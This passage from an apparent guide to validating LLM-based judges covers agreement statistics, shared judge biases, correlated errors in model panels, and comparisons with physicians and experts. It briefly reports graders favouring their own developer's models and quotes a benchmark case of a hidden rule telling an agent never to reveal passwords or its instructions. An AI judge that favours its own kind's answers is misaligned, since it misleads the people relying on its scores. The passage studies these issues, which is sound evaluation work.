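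Human reviewers also need to score some questions more than once. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* (2026) gave its reviewers five of the questions twice to check whether each person agreed with their own earlier score.

Researchers should also keep the judge's raw replies, including those a program can't read. In an experiment in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026), pairs of judges debated which of two answers was better. The program counted an unreadable first reply as a vote for answer A, so two judges whose first replies were unreadable would have appeared to agree. The researchers had not saved the replies, so they could not tell how often this happened. Zhu's judge returned unreadable output for 30 of 210 answers. It was wrong on 4.72% of the readable verdicts, but counting every unreadable verdict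 as an error would raise that to 18.3%.

### Percent agreement, kappa and AC1

Suppose two reviewers each pass or fail 100 answers:

| | Reviewer 2 passes | Reviewer 2 fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Reviewer 1 passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Reviewer 1 fails** | 5 | 5 |

Percent agreement is the share of answers on which the two reviewers give the same verdict, here 90 out of 100, or 0.90. Much of that agreement could be due to chance, because each reviewer passes 90% of the answers. If they assigned those passes at random, they would both pass 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of answers and both fail 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they would agree 82% of the time.

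Cohen's kappa subtracts this chance agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.90 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} = 0.44$$

Here $p_o$ is the percent agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement that random verdicts would produce. The reviewers' agreement was 8 percentage points above chance, out of a possible 18.

Now suppose both reviewers pass 45 answers and both fail 45, and the other 10 are split as before. Agreement is still 0.90, but chance agreement is only 0.50, so kappa is 0.80. Kappa differs between the two cases only because the mix of passes and fails has changed. Statisticians call high agreement with low kappa the kappa paradox.

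Kilem Gwet proposed the coefficient AC1 to avoid it. AC1 has the same form as kappa but a different estimate of chance agreement. For two verdicts, Wongpakaran, Wongpakaran and colleagues (2013), in *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability*, give it as

$$p_e = 2q(1-q)$$

where $q$ is the average share of answers that the reviewers pass. In the first case, $q$ is 0.9, chance agreement is 0.18, and AC1 is (0.90 − 0.18) / 0.82 = 0.88. In the balanced case, it is 0.80, the same as kappa.

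The gap between kappa and AC1 can be just as large in real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators judged whether answers were complete and said yes in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.411 and AC1 was 0.846, both corresponding to raw agreement of about 88%.

Whether kappa or AC1 is more useful depends on what the scores are for. In the table above, when one reviewer fails an answer, the other fails it only half the time. This matters if the goal is to catch bad answers, and the kappa of 0.44 reflects it better than the AC1 of 0.88. It matters less if the goal is only to estimate the overall pass rate, since both reviewers pass 90% of the answers.

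AC1 can also make a careless reviewer look good. Suppose Reviewer 1 passes 90 answers and fails 10, and Reviewer 2 passes all 100 without reading them. Agreement is 0.90, kappa is 0, and AC1 is 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues found a similar result when two interviewers assessed the same ten patients for dependent personality disorder. One interviewer diagnosed it in one patient and the other in none, which gave a kappa of 0 and an AC1 of 0.89. Wongpakaran and colleagues, who include Gwet, count such cases in favour of AC1 because it stays close to the raw agreement. But those ten patients provide no evidence that the two interviewers could agree on who has the disorder.

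The safest practice is therefore to publish the table of verdicts, or at least the raw agreement and the share of passes next to any coefficient, so that readers can work out either figure.

### Grades, scores and larger groups

Kappa treats every disagreement alike, which makes little sense for grades. A reviewer who gives 3 out of 4 is closer to one who gives 4 than to one who gives 0. Weighted kappa takes this into account:

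$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, o_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} w_{ij}\, e_{ij}}$$

Here $o_{ij}$ is the share of answers to which one reviewer gives grade $i$ and the other gives $j$, $e_{ij}$ is the share expected by chance, and $w_{ij}$ is the penalty for that disagreement. The penalty is usually the gap between the grades or its square. With squared gaps, a disagreement of three grades counts nine times as much as a disagreement of one.

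Cohen's kappa and its weighted version compare two reviewers. Fleiss's kappa extends the idea to larger groups, but it ignores the order of grades and requires the same number of verdicts on every answer. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible. It is one minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Researchers find the expected disagreement by pooling everyone's scores and calculating how much two scores drawn at random would differ. Alpha works with any number of reviewers and with categories, grades or numerical scores, even when some reviewers skip answers. Alpha is 0.45 for the first table above, almost the same as kappa, so it doesn't avoid the kappa paradox.

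For numerical scores, researchers often use the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{reviewers}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}$$

The three variances measure how much the answers differ, how much the reviewers differ in harshness, and how much variation remains. If they are 4, 1 and 1, the intraclass correlation is 4/(4 + 1 + 1), or 0.67.

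That is only one version of the intraclass correlation. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* (Geijer, Båth and Wessman, 2025) lists four questions that determine which version to use. Did the same reviewers score every answer? Are they a sample from a larger pool, or the only reviewers of interest? Does the result concern one reviewer's score or the average of several? Do absolute scores matter, or only the order of the answers? If only the order matters, a uniformly harsh reviewer doesn't affect the result, so the reviewer variance drops out and the example gives 4/5, or 0.80. If absolute scores matter and the result is the average of four reviewers, the reviewer and residual variances each shrink to a quarter, giving 4/4.5, or 0.89. Readers can't interpret an intraclass correlation unless the paper reports these choices.

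In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, Krippendorff's alpha was 0.571 for a single annotator's grade from 0 to 4, which is below the level Krippendorff considers reliable. The intraclass correlation for each panel's average grade was 0.802. A study can therefore rely on panel averages even when it shouldn't rely on any one reviewer's grades.

The table below draws on Geijer and colleagues and on James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement statistics for research on language:

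| Statistic | Suitable for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | Categories, two reviewers | Includes agreement by chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Categories, two reviewers | Falls when one verdict is rare |
| Weighted kappa | Ordered grades, two reviewers | Depends on the chosen penalties |
| Krippendorff's alpha | Any scale, any number of reviewers, missing scores | Doesn't separate a harsh reviewer from random error |
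| Gwet's AC1 | Categories, two or more reviewers | Can be high when a reviewer never gives the rare verdict |
| Intraclass correlation | Numerical scores, two or more reviewers | Has several versions that give different results |

### How high is high enough

Many papers describe kappa values in words. The most common scale comes from the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, who in 1977 labelled values from 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial" and anything higher "almost perfect". They called these divisions arbitrary. A kappa of 0.78 is "substantial" on their scale, "good" on Douglas Altman's and "excellent" on Joseph Fleiss's, while 0.39 is "fair" on the first two scales and "poor" on Fleiss's. The minimum acceptable kappa also varies. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) applies a cut-off of 0.60 and notes that many texts argue for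 0.80.

A fixed cut-off is hard to defend because kappa depends so much on the mix of answers. The two pairs of reviewers in the earlier example each disagreed on 10 answers in 100, but only the second pair would meet the 0.60 standard. Geijer and colleagues point out that the labels also don't carry over to other coefficients. The first pair's agreement is "moderate" by kappa but would be "almost perfect" by AC1.

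Sampling error adds uncertainty. With 100 answers, the 95% confidence interval around the first pair's kappa runs from about 0.16 to 0.73, which spans "slight" to "substantial" agreement. The interval would be wider if many of the answers were to the same question, because reviewers who misread a criterion for that question would probably repeat the mistake on each answer.

The consequences of a wrong verdict are a better guide. In both examples, if one reviewer's verdict decides whether an answer passes, 10 answers in 100 would get a different result from the other reviewer. That much disagreement may be acceptable for a rough comparison of two systems, but not for approving medical advice.

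### Repeatable judges with a position bias

The choice of statistic made a large difference in *Reliability without Validity*, in which Justin Norman, Michael Rivera and Alex Hughes collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges. On MT-Bench, where people had labelled 2,391 comparisons between answers, every judge's raw agreement with people was 34 to 41 percentage points higher than its kappa. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa of any judge, at 0.51, and its raw agreement was 0.85.

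Chance agreement can explain only part of this gap between raw agreement and kappa, though Norman and colleagues attribute the gap to it. If chance agreement is about one third, as they estimate, raw agreement of 0.85 would correspond to a kappa of 0.77, a gap of only 8 points. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people called a tie. If kappa includes them, judges' trouble with ties probably accounts for much of the rest of the gap. On RewardBench, where one answer is always better, the same judge's gap was 6 points, about what chance agreement would produce.

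Judges' rankings also changed between benchmarks. Llama 3.3 70B came 5th on MT-Bench but 20th on JudgeBench, which tests whether judges recognise objectively correct answers. The paper's abstract gives the largest change as 14 places, but Llama fell 15 according to the kappas in the paper's results. Some of the movement is unsurprising, because all 21 judges' kappas were within 0.14 of one another on MT-Bench. On JudgeBench, they ranged from 0.27 to 0.88.

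Norman and colleagues then tested repeatability by running judges three to five times on the same comparisons. Two judges scored above 0.95 on Krippendorff's alpha but had a marked position bias. Qwen 3 8B was the most repeatable judge, at 0.992, but also one of the worst. When it saw each pair in both orders, one position won about 69% of the time instead of 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a repeatability of 0.988 and a smaller bias. Kimi K2.5 was less repeatable, at 0.917, but had almost no position bias and did much better than Qwen on JudgeBench, with a kappa of 0.72 against 0.29.

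Other checks would have missed this bias. None of the 21 judges showed much length bias. Soumik found almost no position bias in the same Gemini model, perhaps because the test used identical answers, which a judge can call a tie. Norman and colleagues recommend testing repeatability and position bias together, and checking for position bias before calling a highly repeatable judge reliable.

### Why judges can agree and still be wrong

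Position bias in one judge is easy to find by swapping the order of the answers, but a bias that several judges share is harder to detect because it makes them agree. A simple model shows how much damage a shared bias can do.

Suppose two judges score hospital briefings. Each score is the sum of the briefing's usefulness, a bonus for looking complete that both judges give equally, and random noise that differs between judges:

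$$S_j = U + B + N_j$$

Suppose the three parts are independent and have variances of 1, 3 and 0.5, so the total variance is 4.5. The judges have usefulness and the bonus in common, which gives the correlation between their scores:

$$\frac{1+3}{4.5} = 0.89$$

Only usefulness links a judge's scores to what the manager needs, so the correlation between them is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4.5}} = 0.47$$

Averaging $n$ judges reduces the noise but leaves the bonus alone. The correlation with usefulness becomes

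$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{4 + 0.5/n}}$$

With five judges it is 0.49, and however many more are added, it never exceeds 0.50.

If we remove the shared bonus and raise the noise variance to 3.5, each judge still correlates 0.47 with usefulness, but the judges correlate only 0.22 with one another. They would look much worse than the first pair in an agreement study. Yet the average score of ten such judges correlates 0.86 with usefulness, because most of their error cancels out.

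In this model, a judge's correlation with usefulness can't exceed the square root of its correlation with the other judges. If two judges correlate at 0.22, neither can correlate more than 0.47 with usefulness. If they correlate at 0.89, the limit rises to 0.94, which removes one reason to doubt their scores. It doesn't show that the scores are right, because each judge's actual correlation with usefulness could still be anything from 0 to 0.94.

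Real biases are rarely independent of quality. A briefing that looks complete is often useful too, which would raise all the correlations with usefulness. But in a set of briefings like A and B, where the more complete-looking one gives the wrong advice, the correlations would be even lower than in the model.

### How many opinions a panel provides

The obvious remedy for shared bias is to use judges whose errors differ. Running the same judge several times helps little. On one benchmark, Yang, Hou and Yang found correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 between the errors of repeated runs of Qwen3 judges. Predictions of panel accuracy that treated the votes as independent were off by a median of 7.8 percentage points, compared with 0.8 for predictions that allowed for the correlation.

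Developers often mix models from different companies instead. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether this works with nine models from seven companies. The models decided whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. One hundred people had labelled each item, and Kohli took the most common human label as correct.

To find out how many independent votes the panel was worth, Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the average correlation between those errors, $\bar\phi$. The effective number of votes from $k$ judges is

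$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\phi}$$

A panel of $k$ judges provides $k$ independent votes if their errors are uncorrelated, but only one if their errors are identical. On the main dataset, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges provided the equivalent of 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2, independent votes. At that correlation, no panel could provide more than about 2.6.

The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge. The predicted figure for independent judges was about 94%. On two similar datasets, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 and 6.5 percentage points, although nobody can identify the best judge without correct labels. Having the judges reason step by step made things slightly worse, because it raised the correlation between their errors to 0.46.

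Even unanimous verdicts were less reliable than they seemed. All nine judges agreed on 319 of 1,000 items, and 9.1% of those verdicts were wrong. Kohli estimates that only about 0.02% would have been wrong if the judges' errors had been independent.

Some of this shared error may come from the choice of items. Kohli deliberately included many that people disagreed on, where the most common human label is not necessarily the only reasonable one. But the panel was worth only 2.7 votes even on the 179 items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 2.0 on a separate task with clear correct answers, choosing the better of two responses. Groups of ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 votes, so people's errors overlapped less. Kohli calculated the human figures by drawing labels at random from everyone who labelled an item, so they may not apply to a fixed group of ten people.

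Mixing companies helped only a little, as errors correlated at about 0.44 for two models from the same company and 0.39 for models from different ones. The three pairs with the most similar errors each combined models from different companies, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest correlation, at 0.60. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used models to label products for online shops, found a larger difference, with correlations of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its panel of 21 model and prompt combinations was equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, but it still outperformed every individual judge. Adding a new model family therefore seems more useful than adding another prompt, though neither study suggests that a large panel is much better than a small one. In Kohli's data, five judges provided 90% of the effective votes that nine did.

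Both studies calculated these correlations from known errors, which requires correct labels. Without labels, researchers can measure only how often judges agree, and they can't distinguish agreement on correct verdicts from agreement on wrong ones.

### Three judges and the wrong question

Unbiased judges can still agree on a misleading score if they all answer the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (Rodrigues, 2026) describes how this happened in its author's own research.

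Rodrigues had three AI agents plan a trip together to test whether false information would spread if every agent could read the others' messages. The booking agent's instructions named the wrong destination. A judge compared the agents' output with six facts about the trip and flagged anything that contradicted them. The average hallucination rate was 0.289 when the agents didn't share messages and 0.554 when they did. Rodrigues concluded that the wrong destination had spread from one agent to its teammates.

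The agents' messages suggested otherwise. A planner might write that the booking record lists Lisbon but the task specifies Barcelona. The judge counted such a sentence as a hallucination because it mentioned the wrong city, even though the planner had caught the mistake. Sharing messages gave the agents more of one another's mistakes to report, so the hallucination score rose even if no agent believed them.

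Rodrigues then had three judges from three companies relabel the saved outputs. For each fact, they recorded whether the agent asserted a wrong value as its own, attributed it to someone else, gave the correct value or didn't mention the fact. When Rodrigues counted every mention of a wrong value, as the original judge had, sharing messages still appeared to raise the rate, by 0.20. When only the agents' own assertions counted, the rate changed by −0.02, which is indistinguishable from zero. Of 50 outputs from the booking agent's teammates, 49 attributed the wrong destination to another source and none asserted it.

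The three judges agreed about equally well on both questions. Fleiss's kappa was 0.763 for whether an output asserted a wrong value and 0.775 for whether it mentioned one. Either score would have passed an agreement check, including the one that led to a false conclusion. Adding judges or using more capable ones would not have helped, because they would have answered the original question correctly.

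The corrected result is uncertain because people have not yet checked the judges' labels and only ten trials in the main comparison involved shared messages. In later trials with Claude judges, sharing messages lowered the rate of wrong assertions by 0.05 when both judges had to agree and raised it by 0.02 when one judge was enough. Some false information may therefore have spread, but much less than the original score indicated.

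### A reliability figure that perfect scores can't improve

Some reliability statistics need only one judge and one run. A common example, KR-20, measures internal consistency, or how far answers that meet one criterion also tend to meet the others:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1 - \frac{\sum_j p_j(1-p_j)}{s^2}\right)$$

Here $K$ is the number of criteria, $p_j$ is the share of answers that meet criterion $j$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the total scores. Because anyone with a table of verdicts can calculate this coefficient, people may mistakenly report it as the judge's reliability.

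Zhu tested that reading on short science answers built by a program. The program chose which of ten facts to include in each answer, so Zhu knew the correct verdicts. Claude Haiku 4.5 got nearly 5% of its verdicts wrong across 180 answers. Its verdicts had a KR-20 of 0.5223, and the correct verdicts had 0.5231, so a judge that made no mistakes would have had almost the same unimpressive reliability.

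The figure was low because of how Zhu built the answers. Each fact was present in about 55% of them, and an answer that contained one fact was only slightly more likely to contain the others. With ten criteria and a variance of 4.67 in total scores, the KR-20 formula gives (10/9) × (1 − 2.475/4.67), or 0.52, before a judge scores anything. When Zhu ran simulations that kept the judge's error rate fixed and changed only how much the answers differed in quality, KR-20 ranged from 0.01 to 0.68.

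The two figures match partly by coincidence. Random errors at the judge's actual rates would have lowered KR-20 to about 0.47, but this judge's errors tended to occur together in the same answers, which raised it again. Even if the figures had differed, the calculation couldn't have separated the judge's errors from the differences between answers, because a single judge with a single prompt leaves no other verdicts for comparison.

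Comparing the judge's verdicts with the correct ones was much more informative than the KR-20 of 0.52, which doesn't show which criteria need fixing. The judge wrongly passed 10.4% of the facts that were missing and wrongly failed only 0.1% of those that were present. Five of the 130 facts on the checklists accounted for 25 of its 85 errors, so a developer could start by rewriting those five criteria.

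### What disagreement reveals

Agreement studies are better at exposing problems than at ruling them out. If careful reviewers disagree much more on one criterion than on the rest, its wording should be checked first. They may disagree about what "clear" means, or about whether a risk mentioned in half a sentence counts as explained. Researchers can ask the reviewers how they interpreted the criterion, rewrite it and test it on new answers. Some disagreement will remain if the question is a matter of judgment. *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery* found only modest agreement on some qualities. It recommends comparing automated judges with people on each quality separately, because an overall figure would hide the differences between qualities.

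Running a judge several times on the same answers shows whether its verdicts are stable. Norman and colleagues found that repeatability ranged from 0.888 to 0.992 on MT-Bench across the judges they tested, and was lower for most of them on the harder questions in JudgeBench. Swapping the order of the answers exposed larger problems, with Llama 3.3 70B changing its verdict on 8% of MT-Bench comparisons and 25% of JudgeBench comparisons. A team that tests stability only on easy examples will therefore overestimate how stable its judge is on hard ones.

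Hidden repeats can identify careless human reviewers, who often give the same answer a different score the second time. A reviewer who passes everything will be perfectly consistent, but will have a kappa of 0 with any colleague who fails some answers. Researchers can also recalculate agreement leaving out one reviewer at a time. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, alpha stayed between 0.554 and 0.581 whichever annotator was left out, compared with 0.571 for the whole group, so no single person was responsible for the disagreement. These checks work best when reviewers have enough time. James warns that tight deadlines encourage superficial judgments and can raise agreement for the wrong reasons, for example when rushed reviewers all give credit for the same headings.

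## Comparing the judge with experts

When several language models share a bias, their agreement can't reveal it. Verdicts from an expert come from outside the family of models being scored, so they can expose an error that all the models make. The expert's verdicts can also show that the rubric is wrong, but only if the expert judges the answers without it.

### With the rubric and without it

Researchers can use experts to check whether the judge applies the rubric as an expert would, and whether an expert who hasn't seen the rubric would rank the answers as the judge does.

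An emergency physician who applies the original five criteria to the hospital briefings has to score Briefing B higher, as a careful judge does, and the two agree on all ten verdicts. But if asked which briefing the manager should follow, the physician picks Briefing A.

| Comparison | Result for the briefings | Likely cause of a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Judge with the rubric, physician with the rubric | Same verdicts | The judge misreads answers or criteria |
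| Physician with the rubric, physician without it | Opposite rankings | The rubric rewards the wrong things |

A study can use the same physicians for both comparisons if they rank the briefings before they see the rubric. Physicians who have just checked briefings for options, risks and a headed summary may start to treat those sections as the standard for a good briefing.

### Physicians and the HealthBench judge

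The best-known medical comparison comes from OpenAI, the developer of HealthBench. Physicians decided whether answers met particular criteria, and OpenAI compared their verdicts with those of its judge, GPT-4.1. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026), a reanalysis of the data, reports that 186 physicians gave 60,896 verdicts on 29,511 cases. Each case was one criterion applied to one answer, typically judged by two physicians.

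OpenAI measured the judge's agreement with physicians using macro F1, which averages a score for "met" verdicts and a score for "not met" verdicts. The physicians passed 77% of criteria, so a judge that passed everything would match 77% of their verdicts, but its macro F1 would be about 0.44. GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. It agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another, and both rates ranged from 55% to 75%.

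A newer judge, Gemma 4 31B, matched physicians' verdicts slightly better than their colleagues did. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested it on the same cases and found a macro F1 of 0.698, compared with 0.672 for individual physicians. This doesn't necessarily mean that Gemma has better medical judgment, because a judge that usually gives the most common verdict will match a randomly chosen physician more often than a physician with unusual views will.

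Two judges can also match physicians about equally well and still give different scores. When Gemma graded the model gpt-oss-120b on the consensus criteria, the ones the physicians had checked, Gemma's scores were 6.4 points below those OpenAI published. On the full benchmark and its hardest questions, Gemma's scores were higher than OpenAI's. No single correction could remove both differences, so *MeditronFO* compares models only when the same judge has graded them.

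In *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation, two physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for the same answer differed by an average of 0.235, where a perfect answer scores 1. A judge that matches physicians as well as they match each other could therefore be far from either physician's score on a single answer. On 52 of the original English cases, judges also had lower macro F1 scores than physicians (0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728).

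The choice of physicians may matter too. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese benchmark, compared a group of 90 physicians, mostly residents, with a group of 45 who were nearly all more senior. The two groups' agreement across 82,500 matched verdicts was substantial but uneven. The benchmark's judge had macro F1 scores between 0.81 and 0.84. These are higher than the HealthBench figures, but the criteria differ, so the judge isn't necessarily better.

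All of these comparisons test how well a judge applies a rubric, not whether physicians would choose the high-scoring answers for a patient. In the training experiments described earlier, a panel of models preferred one set of medical answers with the rubric and another without it, which suggests that high-scoring answers can differ from the ones physicians would choose.

### Single criteria in long agent tasks

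Checking a criterion is harder when the evidence is spread over a long record of an agent's work. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (Peng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) introduces RUVerBench, a benchmark of 2,458 items, to measure this. Each item has one criterion, one piece of work and a human verdict. The work is either a research report, averaging about 7,100 tokens, or a record of a coding agent's actions, averaging 49,400.

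In one example, an agent had a hidden instruction never to reveal passwords and never to mention that rule. A user asked for a secret key, and the agent refused, citing the rule. The criterion was whether the agent avoided disclosing its hidden instructions. A judge passed the response because the agent had kept the key secret, even though it had disclosed the instruction by citing it.

Professional annotators and a separate internal group labelled every item independently. They agreed on 90.4% of items, and the researchers settled the rest by rechecking the evidence. The scores below are balanced accuracy, the average of the share of met criteria that a judge passes and the share of unmet criteria that it fails:

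| Type of work | Best judge | Judge's score | People's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research reports | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.7 | 94.5 |
| Coding records | GPT-5.4 | 89.4 | 90.5 |

The human scores are inflated because the final labels came from the same people. When two annotators disagree on a yes-or-no verdict, the final label has to match one of them. If they disagree on 9.6% of items and only those labels can change, they will match the final labels 95.2% of the time on average, whether or not those labels are correct. Similarly, the two physicians in *JHealthBench-L* scored 0.756 against each other but 0.858 and 0.898 against the adjudicated labels. The best judges did not have this advantage, so matching people on RUVerBench is a strong result.

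This result applies to clear criteria, though, because Peng and colleagues removed criteria that called for subjective judgment or that nobody could check from the evidence provided. By contrast, when Borgohain and Mariathas had three models classify the criteria in HealthBench, the models labelled about 70% of them as value judgments.

In most of the remaining errors, judges either gave full credit to an answer that met only part of a criterion or failed an answer for lacking something the criterion didn't require. GPT-5.4 tended to be too strict on coding records and too lenient on research reports. On a sample of the coding items, instructions to be strict raised Qwen3.5-27B's score by 11.8 points and lowered Kimi K2.6's by 9.2, so a developer can't assume that a prompt that worked for one judge will work for its replacement.

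Any two of three leading judges shared an average of 16.1% of their errors on research reports and 20.6% on coding records. If two judges were each wrong on 7% of criteria and their errors were independent, only about 4% of their combined errors would coincide, so the observed overlap suggests that the judges' errors are correlated. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs of one judge helped, with most of the gain coming from the first three to five votes.

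One way to limit credit for partly met criteria is to define partial credit in advance. *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) scores how far an agent's actions reflect particular values, such as loyalty or privacy. Each criterion has three grades, each with a description of the observable behaviour that would earn it. Psychologists proofread every rubric and rewrote unsound criteria. Their approval is evidence that the rubric makes sense, but showing that the judge picks the grades they would pick requires comparing their scores with the judge's on the same records. Dong and colleagues also validate the judge separately.

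### Expert rankings of whole pieces of work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to measuring what experts would choose when they don't have to follow a rubric. It includes tasks from 44 occupations, such as drafting a legal memo or building a financial forecast. The tasks take a professional seven hours on average. For 220 of them, experts in the same occupation ranked unlabelled work by models and by a human professional, and explained their choices in writing. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

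OpenAI also trained a model, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. To measure agreement, Patwardhan and colleagues gave each verdict a value of 1 if it favoured the model's work, 0 if it favoured the human's and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement on one piece of work is then

$$1 - |H - A|$$

where $H$ is the expert's verdict and $A$ is the automated grader's. If the expert prefers the human's work and the grader calls a tie, agreement is 0.5.

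On average, the grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, and experts agreed with one another 70.8% of the time. Two graders who picked winners by tossing a coin would agree 50% of the time. The grader exceeded that level by 15.7 percentage points and the experts by 20.8, so the grader's agreement beyond chance was about a quarter lower than the experts'.

The grader was weakest on work by capable OpenAI models, where its agreement with experts was below the average. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers. Those are the models OpenAI would most want to compare with competitors. The researchers recommend expert comparison as the main method and don't consider the grader a full substitute.

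GDPval validates a judge that compares whole pieces of work, so its results don't show whether a rubric's scores agree with experts' judgments. A team with a rubric could use the same design by collecting expert rankings first, then checking how often experts preferred the answer with the higher rubric score.

### The alternative annotator test

An agreement figure alone can't establish whether a judge can replace an expert, because there is no agreed threshold for how high it must be. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) propose a statistical test for this decision in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*. The test needs at least three people to have scored the same answers, and 50 to 100 answers are usually enough.

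Suppose three physicians and a judge each pass or fail 100 hospital briefings. The test leaves out one physician, say Dr Adams, and uses the other two as the reference. For each briefing, we count how many of those two agreed with the judge and how many agreed with Dr Adams. The one with the higher count does better on that briefing.

Say the judge does better on 12 briefings, Dr Adams does better on 18, and they tie on 70. Ties count for both, so the judge does at least as well as Dr Adams on 82% of briefings, and Dr Adams does at least as well as the judge on 88%. The null hypothesis, which the judge has to overturn, is

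$$H_0:\ \rho_{\text{judge}} \le \rho_{\text{expert}} - \varepsilon$$

Here $\rho_{\text{judge}}$ is 0.82, $\rho_{\text{expert}}$ is 0.88, and $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the judge being cheaper. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the human annotators are experts, 0.15 for trained workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.

With an allowance of 0.2, the judge wins the comparison if a t-test shows that it trails Dr Adams by less than 20 percentage points. It trails by 6, and the p-value is about 0.006, so the judge wins. With an allowance of 0.1, the p-value would be about 0.23 and the judge would not win.

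The test then repeats the comparison for the other two physicians and corrects for making three comparisons. If the other two p-values are 0.012 and 0.20, the judge still wins against two of the three physicians after the correction. It passes because it only has to win against at least half, even though it matched the other physicians less often than Dr Adams did.

Whether a model passes therefore depends heavily on the allowance. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model failed when the allowance was below 0.05, and nearly all passed when it was above 0.3. The suggested values are also most generous for tasks where people are most expensive to hire, and in medicine those may be the tasks where mistakes do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues list the seriousness of mistakes among the reasons for choosing a different value, and a team grading medical advice has good reason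 to choose a smaller one.

Passing supports the conclusion that the judge is an acceptable alternative to hiring another person from the same pool, for answers like those tested and with the same scoring instructions. It doesn't show that the people in the pool score correctly, or that the judge will do as well on another rubric or on answers from a newer model.

A judge can even pass by giving most items the same score. On one dataset, people rated how consistent summaries were with their source and gave the top score 89% of the time. Of the six models, only Mistral 7B passed on this quality, because it also gave most summaries the top score. Over the whole dataset, its scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with people's. Calderon and colleagues propose giving rare scores more weight to prevent this.

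The original test requires the same people to score all the answers, which large projects can rarely arrange. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It draws three human scores for each answer, replaces one with the judge's and checks how much Krippendorff's alpha falls. By default, disagreement may rise by a tenth. If alpha is 0.60 among people, disagreement is 0.40 and may rise by 0.04, so alpha has to stay above 0.56 after allowing for sampling error. Each answer still needs at least three human scores, which most HealthBench cases don't have.

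Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations. Results depended heavily on the task. Every judge passed for restaurant reviews, and none passed for a dataset about loneliness, where people agreed very closely. One dataset of images had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could check the test's decisions. The test passed eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, and none of the 36 less accurate ones.

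The test is uninformative when people barely agree, because replacing one noisy score with another changes little. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when alpha among people was below 0.1. Omar and colleagues therefore recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. They also acknowledge that no test based on human scores can fully guard against a bias that people and the judge share.

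### Experts can be wrong too

A sceptic might reply that experts are a poor reference. They disagree, they get tired, and good presentation sways them as well.

HealthBench's physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases, and Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists reading breast biopsies agreed with the reference diagnosis 75.3% of the time, falling to 48% for borderline abnormalities. Only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench verdicts came from some physicians being harsher than others, and 15.8% came from differences between criteria. The remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case, including how each physician reacted to it. Removing the verdicts of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by only 0.06 percentage points.

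When a conversation lacked necessary context or was ambiguously worded, the odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high, which would raise a 20% chance to 39%. Genuine medical uncertainty made no detectable difference. Researchers can therefore reduce disagreement by supplying the missing facts, although missing context and ambiguous wording explained only about 3% of the variation.

Fatigue is harder to measure, but the workload in these studies is heavy. Labelling RUVerBench took about 500 hours. An expert who skims a 49,400-token record may look for headings and key words, as a weak judge does. Shorter sessions and requiring experts to cite the passage behind each label should help.

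Presentation clearly affected experts' rankings in GDPval, so the rankings don't measure substance alone. Claude Opus 4.1 ranked best overall and did especially well on formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 did especially well on accuracy and lost mainly because of formatting errors. Much of this may be fair, since a client can't use a slide deck with overlapping text. Style may also have revealed which system wrote each response, because Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

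Patwardhan and colleagues used the written reasons to separate losses caused by poor formatting from those caused by ignored instructions or wrong figures. Without the reasons, a preference for attractive slides would look the same in the data as a preference for correct calculations.

### When more than one verdict is defensible

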